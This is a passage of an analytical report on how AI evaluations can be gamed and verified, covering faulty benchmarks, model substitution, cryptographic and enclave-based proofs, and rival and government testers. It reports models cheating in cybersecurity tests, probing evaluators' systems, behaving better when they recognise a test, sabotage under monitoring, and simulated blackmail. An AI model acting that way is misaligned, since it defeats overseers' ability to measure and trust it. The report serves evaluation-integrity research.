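A lab can get a low score on a danger test by stopping the testing early. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on 20% of its attempts. The lab could truthfully report a 20% success rate, although an attacker with ten attempts would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once. Readers of the report usually can't tell whether extra attempts, better tools or more time were still helping when the testing stopped, but a tester who watched the runs would know.

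A faulty test can lower a score too, and SWE-bench Verified had many faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test failed any program that lacked a function called "get_annotation", though the problem didn't require one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

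About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If a model couldn't pass any of them without inside knowledge, its highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. The limit isn't strict, since o3 may have solved some of these problems occasionally. But a model that had seen the answers could beat a more capable one that hadn't.

OpenAI checked only problems that a model had trouble with, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad repairs. It had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers found tests that let incomplete repairs pass in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI-assisted reviewers found them in 4.1%.

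OpenAI had a reason to look for errors that lowered its models' scores, as it did with the puzzle games. An outside reviewer of a danger test can't count on the lab having such a reason, so the reviewer should start with the tasks the model failed, and would need the transcripts to do that.

### Testing another version or leaving out a test

In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, and people who used it wondered why it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Users had reason to suspect this because they could try the released model. Rival labs can't try a model that its developer keeps for internal research.

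The mismatch can also arise after an honest test. A lab may give a model new tools, or let it work for longer, and keep citing the old score. The model's name stays the same, so an outsider would need proof of which version the lab tested.

Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose a lab runs 20 tests for one danger and its model exceeds the threshold on four of them. The lab could report only the other 16, and every sentence in the report could be accurate. Outsiders can ask why a test from the last report is missing, but they won't know to ask about one the lab has never mentioned.

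A lab can also have a good reason to drop a test. OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified were convincing, and it published examples that others could check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also rates the benchmark "Flawed". But a lab with an embarrassing result could claim that the test was faulty without publishing any evidence. To prevent this, labs could agree on the list of tests before anyone sees a result, and justify any later change with evidence.

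### Why cheating and drift look alike

A training team makes hundreds of small choices and tends to keep the ones that improve its scores. Each choice may be sensible, but together they can fit a model to a test as closely as a deliberate plan would, and outsiders can't tell the difference from the published score.

Inside the lab, the order of events gives some indication of intent. A manager who dropped a test before seeing the result probably did so because of the test's quality. If the manager dropped it the day after a bad result, colleagues would have reason to ask questions. Messages between staff might settle the matter, but outsiders rarely see them or know the order of events.

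An agreement that punished only intentional gaming would therefore be difficult to enforce. A more practical agreement would require labs to log every run, report changes to the list of tests, and correct a score when they discover a problem. A lab that had drifted into gaming unintentionally would then have to correct its results, but not confess to wrongdoing. Concealing a run would break the agreement whatever the lab's reasons.

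### When the model cheats

A model can also game a test without anyone at the lab wanting it to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers the British institute's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Every model the institute examined for cheating sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs.

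One task was impossible because of a setup mistake, and a model attempting it was so persistent that it ran code on an outside website to try to get into AISI's systems, setting off a security alert. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. Often they hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning.

This kind of gaming usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a set of 40 hacking tasks, NIST, the American standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 had taken an answer from the internet. Such cases also distort comparisons between labs because, as NIST noted, they penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. Many of them can be found in transcripts, which AISI reviews by hand before it publishes a capability result. But AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's own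 staff presumably had.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, usually makes the model look safer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) traces its rise over a single year. Marius Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model its staff saw spontaneously mention that it might be in a test, doing so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

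In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported on an experimental training run for capability that included no safety training. Awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% of cases at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The later checkpoint regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Its reasoning also included speculation that there might be a second, hidden evaluation behind the obvious one.

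Apollo then edited the models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. This is fairly strong evidence that recognising a test can cause a model to behave better. The effect was partial, though, and Hobbhahn noted that deleting the visible remarks might not remove the awareness behind them.

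The finding casts doubt on some impressive safety results. OpenAI reported that training had cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. It cautioned that the model's greater awareness of being tested might have affected the result, and according to Hobbhahn, some of the training at least doubled how often models mentioned tests. The improvement may be mostly real, but the test can't show how much of it would persist in ordinary use.

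The labs don't seem to have wanted their models to become more aware of being tested. Apollo removed examples that mentioned tests from its training data, but awareness still rose. Anthropic also saw it rise while training Claude Opus 4.5, whose training procedure differed from that of an earlier model with similar levels of awareness. Hobbhahn concluded that other labs should expect the same when they train models with reinforcement learning.

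Newer figures are harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that awareness had fallen by four fifths, but the answers to direct questions suggest that it had more than tripled. Direct questions are also imperfect, because they may prompt a model to recognise something it hadn't considered during the task. Low rates of stated awareness are common elsewhere too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models on an honesty test and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

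An invented example shows how test recognition can distort a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 12.5% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 8.75% of them. If its successor behaves no better but recognises 45.5% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 5.45%. The lab could honestly report that misbehaviour in tests had fallen by more than a third. A reader who corrected for stated awareness of 2.3% would estimate a true rate of 5.6%, still far below 10%.

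When a model behaves differently during tests, the lab's internal decisions suffer as much as its public claims. The staff may be as mistaken as everyone else, and could release a dangerous model in good faith. By contrast, when a lab reports only the best of ten versions, its staff still know about the other nine.

Outsiders also cannot reliably tell from a model's internals whether it knows it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose models behave this way, then on edited transcripts.

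The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a well-known multiple-choice test, but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests. The second figure rose to 94.3% when a prompt told the model it was being evaluated. The researchers tried three types of methods for reading the model's internal state, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. They considered this an easy case because the model mostly relied on obvious cues. But they had deliberately trained the model not to mention tests, so it may not resemble models that stop mentioning them on their own.

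Insiders still have advantages. They can compare checkpoints, as OpenAI and Apollo did, whereas an outsider with only the finished model would have seen the 20.6% but not the rise. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests and in real work. And they know whether training discouraged the model from mentioning tests, which would help explain a fall from 11.0% to 2.3%. These clues don't give them a dependable answer, so the gap between insiders and outsiders is smaller here than it is for hidden runs or missing tests.

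An agreement shouldn't set a limit on stated awareness alone. A lab could meet the limit by training its model not to mention awareness, which would make the model's reasoning less useful to everyone. Hobbhahn worries that any attempt to reduce awareness could hide it without making it less common. More realistic tests may help, but they take much longer to build. In one of Apollo's tests, an OpenAI model did not accept that the successor described in the scenario was real, and the researchers had to rewrite the whole setup.

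### Random, partly hidden tests

Labs have less reason to train for particular questions if they don't know which ones are coming. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues worked out when this uncertainty should push a developer towards broad improvement. In their model, an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer decides what AI system to build, and then the evaluator draws the tasks.

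A developer that knows which skill a test will cover can score higher with a worse model. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide among four equally important skills, and its score on each is ten times the square root of the effort it spends there. If the evaluator announces that it will test only the first skill, the developer puts all its effort into that one, scoring 100 on the test but averaging 25 across the four skills. If the evaluator will test one skill at random, the developer does best by spending 25 units on each, which gives it a test score of 50 and an average of 50.

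Truong and colleagues proved that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. With one hidden task drawn at random, the developer prepares for all the tasks it thinks might come up, including some that the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is then at most

4 × *B* × *D*.

*B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. *D* measures the gap between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The loss can't exceed *B* anyway, so the guarantee is informative only when *D* is below a quarter. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator has overlooked some danger will still neglect that danger.

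A score based on one random task is very noisy, so a pause worth billions of dollars could hardly depend on it. If a model's scores across tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over *k* random tasks has a standard error of about 20/√*k*. That is 20 points for one task, about 6 for ten, and about 2 for 100.

Using more tasks also reveals more about how the evaluator chooses them. In the model, the limit on the loss rises with *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *k* is the number of tasks per round, *t* the number of rounds and *N* the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, the fraction reaches one half after four rounds of 100 tasks, or after 40 rounds of ten. The evaluator can slow this by using fewer tasks, which makes scores noisier, or offset it by continually finding and filling gaps in the test.

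Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to a public test. Without corrections, the developer's training moved further from what society needed as the rounds went on, but with them the gap grew at first and then shrank. Because this was a simulation, no lab actually changed its behaviour. The theory also depends on developers' beliefs about a test, which evaluators can't easily measure.

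The theory also assumes that developers respond by improving at the tasks they expect. It doesn't cover a lab that submits a different version of its model, doesn't try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, or reports only its best run. A model may also recognise a new question as a test as easily as an old one. Random hidden tasks therefore work well against training for the test but poorly against most other ways of gaming it.

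Secrecy also makes the evaluator harder to check. Truong and colleagues recommend that private benchmarks keep their questions secret but come with a public account of what they measure and why their scores are meaningful, much as the makers of the SAT, an American college admissions test, provide. Rivals could then criticise the design, but they would have to trust the evaluator not to choose questions that favoured a paying client.

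Keeping the questions secret is also harder than for the SAT. When evaluators test a model over the internet, they send every question to the lab's computers, where the lab can store it for later training. An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the lab would have to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

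## Proving which model was tested without revealing secrets

An outside test usually risks exposing either the lab's weights or the evaluator's questions. In most cases the evaluator shares its questions and relies on a contract or on the lab's promise not to store them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that questions can still leak into training data by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

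A rival lab that relies on the score can't see the model's weights or the test questions. It needs evidence that the score came from the model the tested lab actually uses.

| Method | Hides the questions from the lab? | Hides the weights from the evaluator? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Only until the test begins | Yes | The lab runs a different model |
| Trusted third party | Yes | Yes | The third party leaks a secret or makes a mistake |
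| Secure hardware | Yes | Yes | Someone breaks the chip's protection, or unchecked code misbehaves |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | The lab trains on the questions |
| Hashed answer key | No, only the answers | Yes | The lab misreports the score |
| Comparing answers | No | Yes | The questions miss the difference |

### Publishing a fingerprint

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find another file that matches it. A lab can therefore publish a checkpoint's fingerprint before a test without revealing the model. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the lab can't later pass off a different file as the original.

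An evaluator can commit to its questions and scoring code in the same way to show that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. If someone might guess the questions, the evaluator adds a long random string before hashing them, so nobody can confirm a guess.

Labs face no technical obstacle to fingerprinting even the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second would need about 33 minutes to fingerprint it. If labs had to publish a fingerprint for every version they tested, rivals could also count the versions behind a reported best score.

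But a fingerprint identifies a file without proving that anyone tested it. A lab could publish the fingerprint of one model and test another, and outsiders would have to trust the lab unless an inspector could examine the file and repeat the test. Compressing a model for release also changes its fingerprint, even if its behaviour barely changes. Adding a powerful new tool leaves the fingerprint of the weights the same, so the lab would need to commit to the harness and settings too.

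### Giving both secrets to a third party

The lab could give its model, and the evaluator its questions, to an escrow agent, an organisation they both trust. The agent would run the test, report the score and delete everything. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, does something similar, with much weaker security, when it scores competitors' models on hidden questions.

Outsiders would have to trust this organisation completely to confirm that it had received the right model, to run the test properly and to keep no copies, which is difficult to prove. Running the test would cost about as much as usual, but the organisation would need a computing cluster suited to the lab's software, and probably help from the lab's engineers. If it held models from several labs, it would also be a very attractive target for thieves.

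As far as Trask and colleagues know, no lab has given an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a frontier model so that the evaluator could keep its benchmark questions secret. An inspector could instead bring the questions to the lab's data centre and supervise their deletion afterwards. The model would stay there, but the questions would pass through machines that the lab controls.

### Secure hardware

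Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. It can do the escrow agent's job without any person seeing both secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have agreed on.
2. The chip signs a statement containing the software's fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer controls. This is hardware attestation. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint.
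3. The lab sends its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and scoring code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model, code and questions.
5. When customers later use the model in an enclave, each reply comes with a signed statement that it came from a model with the same fingerprint.

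Step 5 solves the problem that a fingerprint alone can't, but only if the lab serves its customers from enclaves. A model that only the lab's staff use isn't covered unless the lab runs it in enclaves too.

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors because the enclaves they chose didn't support the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% overhead for its H100 chip, but they didn't measure it.

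Memory limits also forced the prototype to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU, where it could also process more text. The procedure can prove that a lab made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two models are equally capable. In a test of dangerous abilities, a 7.5-point gap could put the compressed model below a threshold that the original would cross.

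Anyone relying on an enclave must trust the chip's manufacturer and all the software inside the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that current AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make it harder to fake a result, but a leak from any one of them would expose the model or the questions.

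### The trials with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tried out an enclave with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data in place of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest preparing and approving the code.

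In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with both a proprietary model and a secret test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

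The trial is good evidence that two organisations can agree to work this way, but weaker evidence that a rival should trust the result. Both sides have secret code as well as secret data, so each has to approve code it can't fully read. The plan was to restrict hidden code to an approved list of functions, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to comply proved too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed with some code that nobody outside Google had inspected.

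Normally, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave, but in this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild parts of the system software to check that its fingerprint was correct. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they don't describe any check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use.

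Flash Lite is also relatively small and ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The team's next goal is encrypted clusters of that kind. Clusters add the risk that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

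### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given score. Their software translates the model into a long list of mathematical conditions that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The lab then produces a short proof that all the conditions hold.

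The lab can do the same after release. A customer who doubts that a particular answer came from the tested model can challenge the lab to prove it. Random challenges would make it risky for the lab to substitute another model, and would take much less work than proving every answer.

This method requires the least trust, since a checker relies only on the mathematics and the proving software. But the lab has to run the model itself, so it sees the questions, and the proof protects only the lab's secrets. A lab could train on the questions and then give a valid proof of its inflated score.

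Generating the proofs is also very slow. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. They concluded that the method was not yet practical for frontier models. Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

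At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one run each would take four and a half days. If a frontier model needed 100 times as much computation and the proving time rose in proportion, the test would take about 450 days, though many machines could share the work. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a proof by layers of the model to allow this. A lab can also save work by committing to its weights once and reusing the commitment in later audits, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes. That study estimated the resources needed to prove how a model was trained, but only for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

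*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the lab commit to every intermediate value in the calculation and then reveal the values along a sampled path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds. This method makes proofs practical for much larger models, but a checker who sees only part of the calculation may miss an error elsewhere, and each check reveals a few of the model's weights.

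### Hashed answer keys

An earlier proposal addressed the narrower problem that publishing a bioweapons test with its answers would give readers a guide to bioweapons. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions with only hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the correct answers. A lab would hash its model's answers and check them against the published hashes. Several experts would answer each question independently, and an auditor would discard any question on which their hashed answers disagreed.

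An answer has to match exactly, since a single different letter changes the hash. The method therefore works for the name of a chemical but not for a plan or a piece of advice. The answer must also be hard to guess, because an attacker could hash "yes" and "no" and see which matched. Bricman proposed a deliberately slow hash function that takes a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. A fairly knowledgeable model could speed this up by putting the most likely names first.

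Marking the test needs little computing power, even for a frontier model, because the slow step doesn't depend on the model's size. But Bricman only proposed the protocol and didn't try it on a frontier model. He also acknowledged that it can't ensure that whoever takes the test is honest. A lab that wanted a low score could report one, or let its model answer badly.

### Comparing the tested model with the released one

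Evaluators can also look for a substituted model without using cryptography. They ask the tested model and the released model the same questions, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

The simplest comparison is of accuracy. With 5% significance and 80% power (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the number of questions needed for each model is roughly

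*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Here *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the gap to detect. At 80% accuracy, detecting a gap of 5 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 questions for each model. Detecting a gap of 1 point requires about 25,000. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

Comparing the full text of answers is more efficient than comparing accuracy, since two equally accurate models can word things differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia and measured how closely the answers matched, character by character or token by token. With 25 passages and about ten answers to each, their method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression. It could also often detect further training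 on a small set of code.

Researchers checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released models. If all 31 had run those models correctly, chance would have produced one or two false alarms, so most of the differences were probably real. The services weren't necessarily dishonest, because setting a model up badly can also change its answers.

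This method can miss small differences. It was much less likely to detect when a service stored the model's numbers at slightly lower precision. That change is usually harmless, but a small change in a model's wording could also accompany a large change in a dangerous ability that the questions don't cover. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same method on unofficial services that claimed to sell access to well-known models, and cautioned that a match on the sampled questions doesn't certify the service.

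Random questions can also miss rare differences. Suppose the released model behaves differently on one request in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 questions has less than a 10% chance of including such a request, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 questions. If the change appears only after a secret phrase, random questions will almost certainly not reveal it.

This method requires little cooperation from the lab once the evaluator has a trustworthy set of answers from the tested model. It already works on commercial models, but evaluators can't use it on models that a lab keeps for its own staff. A lab could also give the tested model only to accounts it recognises as the evaluator's, so evaluators would have to ask some questions through ordinary accounts.

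### What a proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of which model was tested can't show that the testers tried hard enough. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the model scored 51.4%, but it would have scored 57.4% if the answers that the software couldn't read had been excluded. Someone who saw only the signed score couldn't tell that formatting had lowered it by 6 points. Secure hardware may even discourage thorough elicitation, because a tester who wants to try a new tool may need both sides to approve the code again.

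A proof also can't show that the test measures the danger. South and colleagues wrote that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a hacking test is too easy or leaves out an important kind of attack, the score will be misleading even if the proof is valid.

A proof about one model also cannot rule out the existence of a stronger one. A lab could submit an older checkpoint, prove everything about it and keep a more capable model for its own research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could prove a lab ran automated tests at regular intervals during training. This would make it harder to hide a model trained on that hardware, but not one trained on other hardware.

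The lab's own staff can determine which model was tested much more easily than outsiders can, because the training records should identify the tested checkpoint and list any stronger one that the lab didn't submit.

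## Choosing who runs the tests and who pays them

A lab that tests a model for its own decisions can use its own staff, because nobody outside the lab has to trust the results. Rivals who are asked to slow down because of a result will want to know who ran the test and what they stood to gain or lose. The tester could be a competing lab, a government institute or an independent organisation.

### Letting rivals test each other

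Competing labs have engineers who know how to test a frontier model, plenty of computing power, and a commercial reason to look for faults. A lab that tests its rival's model also doesn't need to trust anyone else's results. But it gains if the rival has to stop, so it may exaggerate what it finds, and it may use its access to learn how the rival's model works. Two labs that test each other could also tacitly agree to be lenient.

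The best evidence comes from an exercise in June and early July 2025, in which Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It was published in August, on the same day as OpenAI's results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025).

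All six models were already public. Each lab tested the other's models through an API, the interface software developers use, and each relaxed some of its own filters that would have blocked the tests. Both labs mainly studied how the models tended to behave in artificial situations, and did not estimate how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude trained to comply with almost any request simulated the users and made up the scenarios. A second copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI used a larger number of narrower tests, many of which it also runs on its own models before release.

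| Behaviour | Tester | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied, usually after one direct request; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | About 4% of transcripts for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | 9% of runs for o3, 1% for o4-mini |
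| Protecting a secret password | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
| Scheming in 13 scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

In one of OpenAI's scheming scenarios, the model had to promise not to use a powerful tool before receiving it, and then had an incentive to break the promise. In another, the model's research funding depended on a test score staying low, and OpenAI checked whether the model would sabotage the test.

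Bowman and colleagues found no model that was "egregiously misaligned", and judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. But the favourable view of o3 depended partly on the method. When Anthropic used a different automated tester, which generated its own attacks, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting misuse.

### What the two labs admitted about their tests

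Anthropic had built its test harness for Claude, and the harness put tool commands into the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's standard format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool they hadn't called. The harness also discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. Anthropic couldn't read that reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's and printed extracts. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's software didn't support it.

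These limits directly affected the result of one test, SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to do an ordinary task and a harmful one while a second model watches for anything suspicious. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software harness, which made OpenAI's models less capable overall. If the labs had agreed to add safeguards above a certain score, Anthropic's harness could have pushed OpenAI's models below that score.

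OpenAI's tests were uneven in other ways. Its red-teamers had found many of the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and staff reused them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. OpenAI also left out developer messages, a layer of instructions that Claude lacks. In a test that asked models to tutor a student without giving away the answer, adding such a message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Both labs warned readers against precise comparisons.

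### What the exercise shows about trust

Each lab published results that a purely self-interested rival would have left out. Anthropic praised o3. In OpenAI's test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI staff read many of the apparent failures, decided that their automated grader had caused most of the gap, and said so. The grader had often mistaken a polite redirection for compliance, and did so more often with Claude.

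The labs had little to lose by being this fair. Customers could already try the models, no test result would have obliged anyone to pause, and each lab knew the other was about to publish a report on it. They also exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can learn from each other's tests, but we can't infer much from it about whether a lab would accept a competitor's finding that its next model was too dangerous to train.

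Shortly after the joint tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Researchers at both companies still wanted to continue joint testing, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped it would become a "regular practice".

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been negotiating a legally binding agreement early that year to test each other's models. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that it is unclear whether they concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that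 both companies declined to comment.

The draft excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, so it wouldn't have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had not yet released. In September, Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, proposed a stronger check, peer review in which rival labs would test each other's models before release. Those tests would come early enough to affect a launch, but each lab would have to show its competitors the model it was about to sell.

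It would also need good lawyers. SBS reports that a few days after Altman and Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate its pace, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over it. An agreement to run tests is probably easier to defend than an agreement to pause, since it doesn't by itself limit what anyone sells.

Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would reach more people with less effort. But labs can also train on what is published, which makes the materials better suited to research than to an agreement with penalties.

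### Government institutes

A government institute has no model to sell, and its staff don't need the lab's fee to keep their jobs. It can also employ people with security clearances, which matters for tests involving nuclear or biological weapons because even the questions may be secret. The UK's AI Security Institute has published awkward findings about OpenAI's models, including the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and has suffered no obvious commercial consequences.

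The British institute's legal position is much weaker than its technical one. It has no statutory power to demand a model and depends on labs' agreement for early access. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so a lab that disliked the results could cooperate less next time. Voluntary access can also leave out something important, as it did when the British institute had an incomplete view of GPT-5.4's reasoning.

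The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it demand access and fine a company that refuses. But if the office has few experienced testers, it might still depend on the lab to tell it how to get a model to perform at its best.

Governments also have interests, since they want their own companies to succeed and their armed forces and intelligence agencies may want to use the models. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were less secure. The US commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well have been right, but a Chinese lab would have had reason to doubt them.

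A change of government can also change what an institute looks for. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. An agreement meant to last through several generations of models would need evaluators whose priorities didn't depend on who was in government.

No general arrangement makes one country's result binding in another. A British finding that a model is dangerous has no legal force in the United States, and the AI Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to accept a British or American test. Governments have solved a similar problem for medicines. After years of checking each other's inspectors, the United States and the European Union now recognise each other's inspections of drug factories.

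AI institutes are at an earlier stage. In their first joint exercise, three of them got different scores from the same model and had to compare code to find out why. Before fully recognizing one another's results, they could start by accepting one another's raw transcripts and scoring them again themselves. That would work between close allies. An American lab would be much less willing to hold back based on a Chinese government test of a Chinese model, and Chinese labs would presumably be just as reluctant to rely on CAISI's tests.

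### When the tested firm chooses and pays

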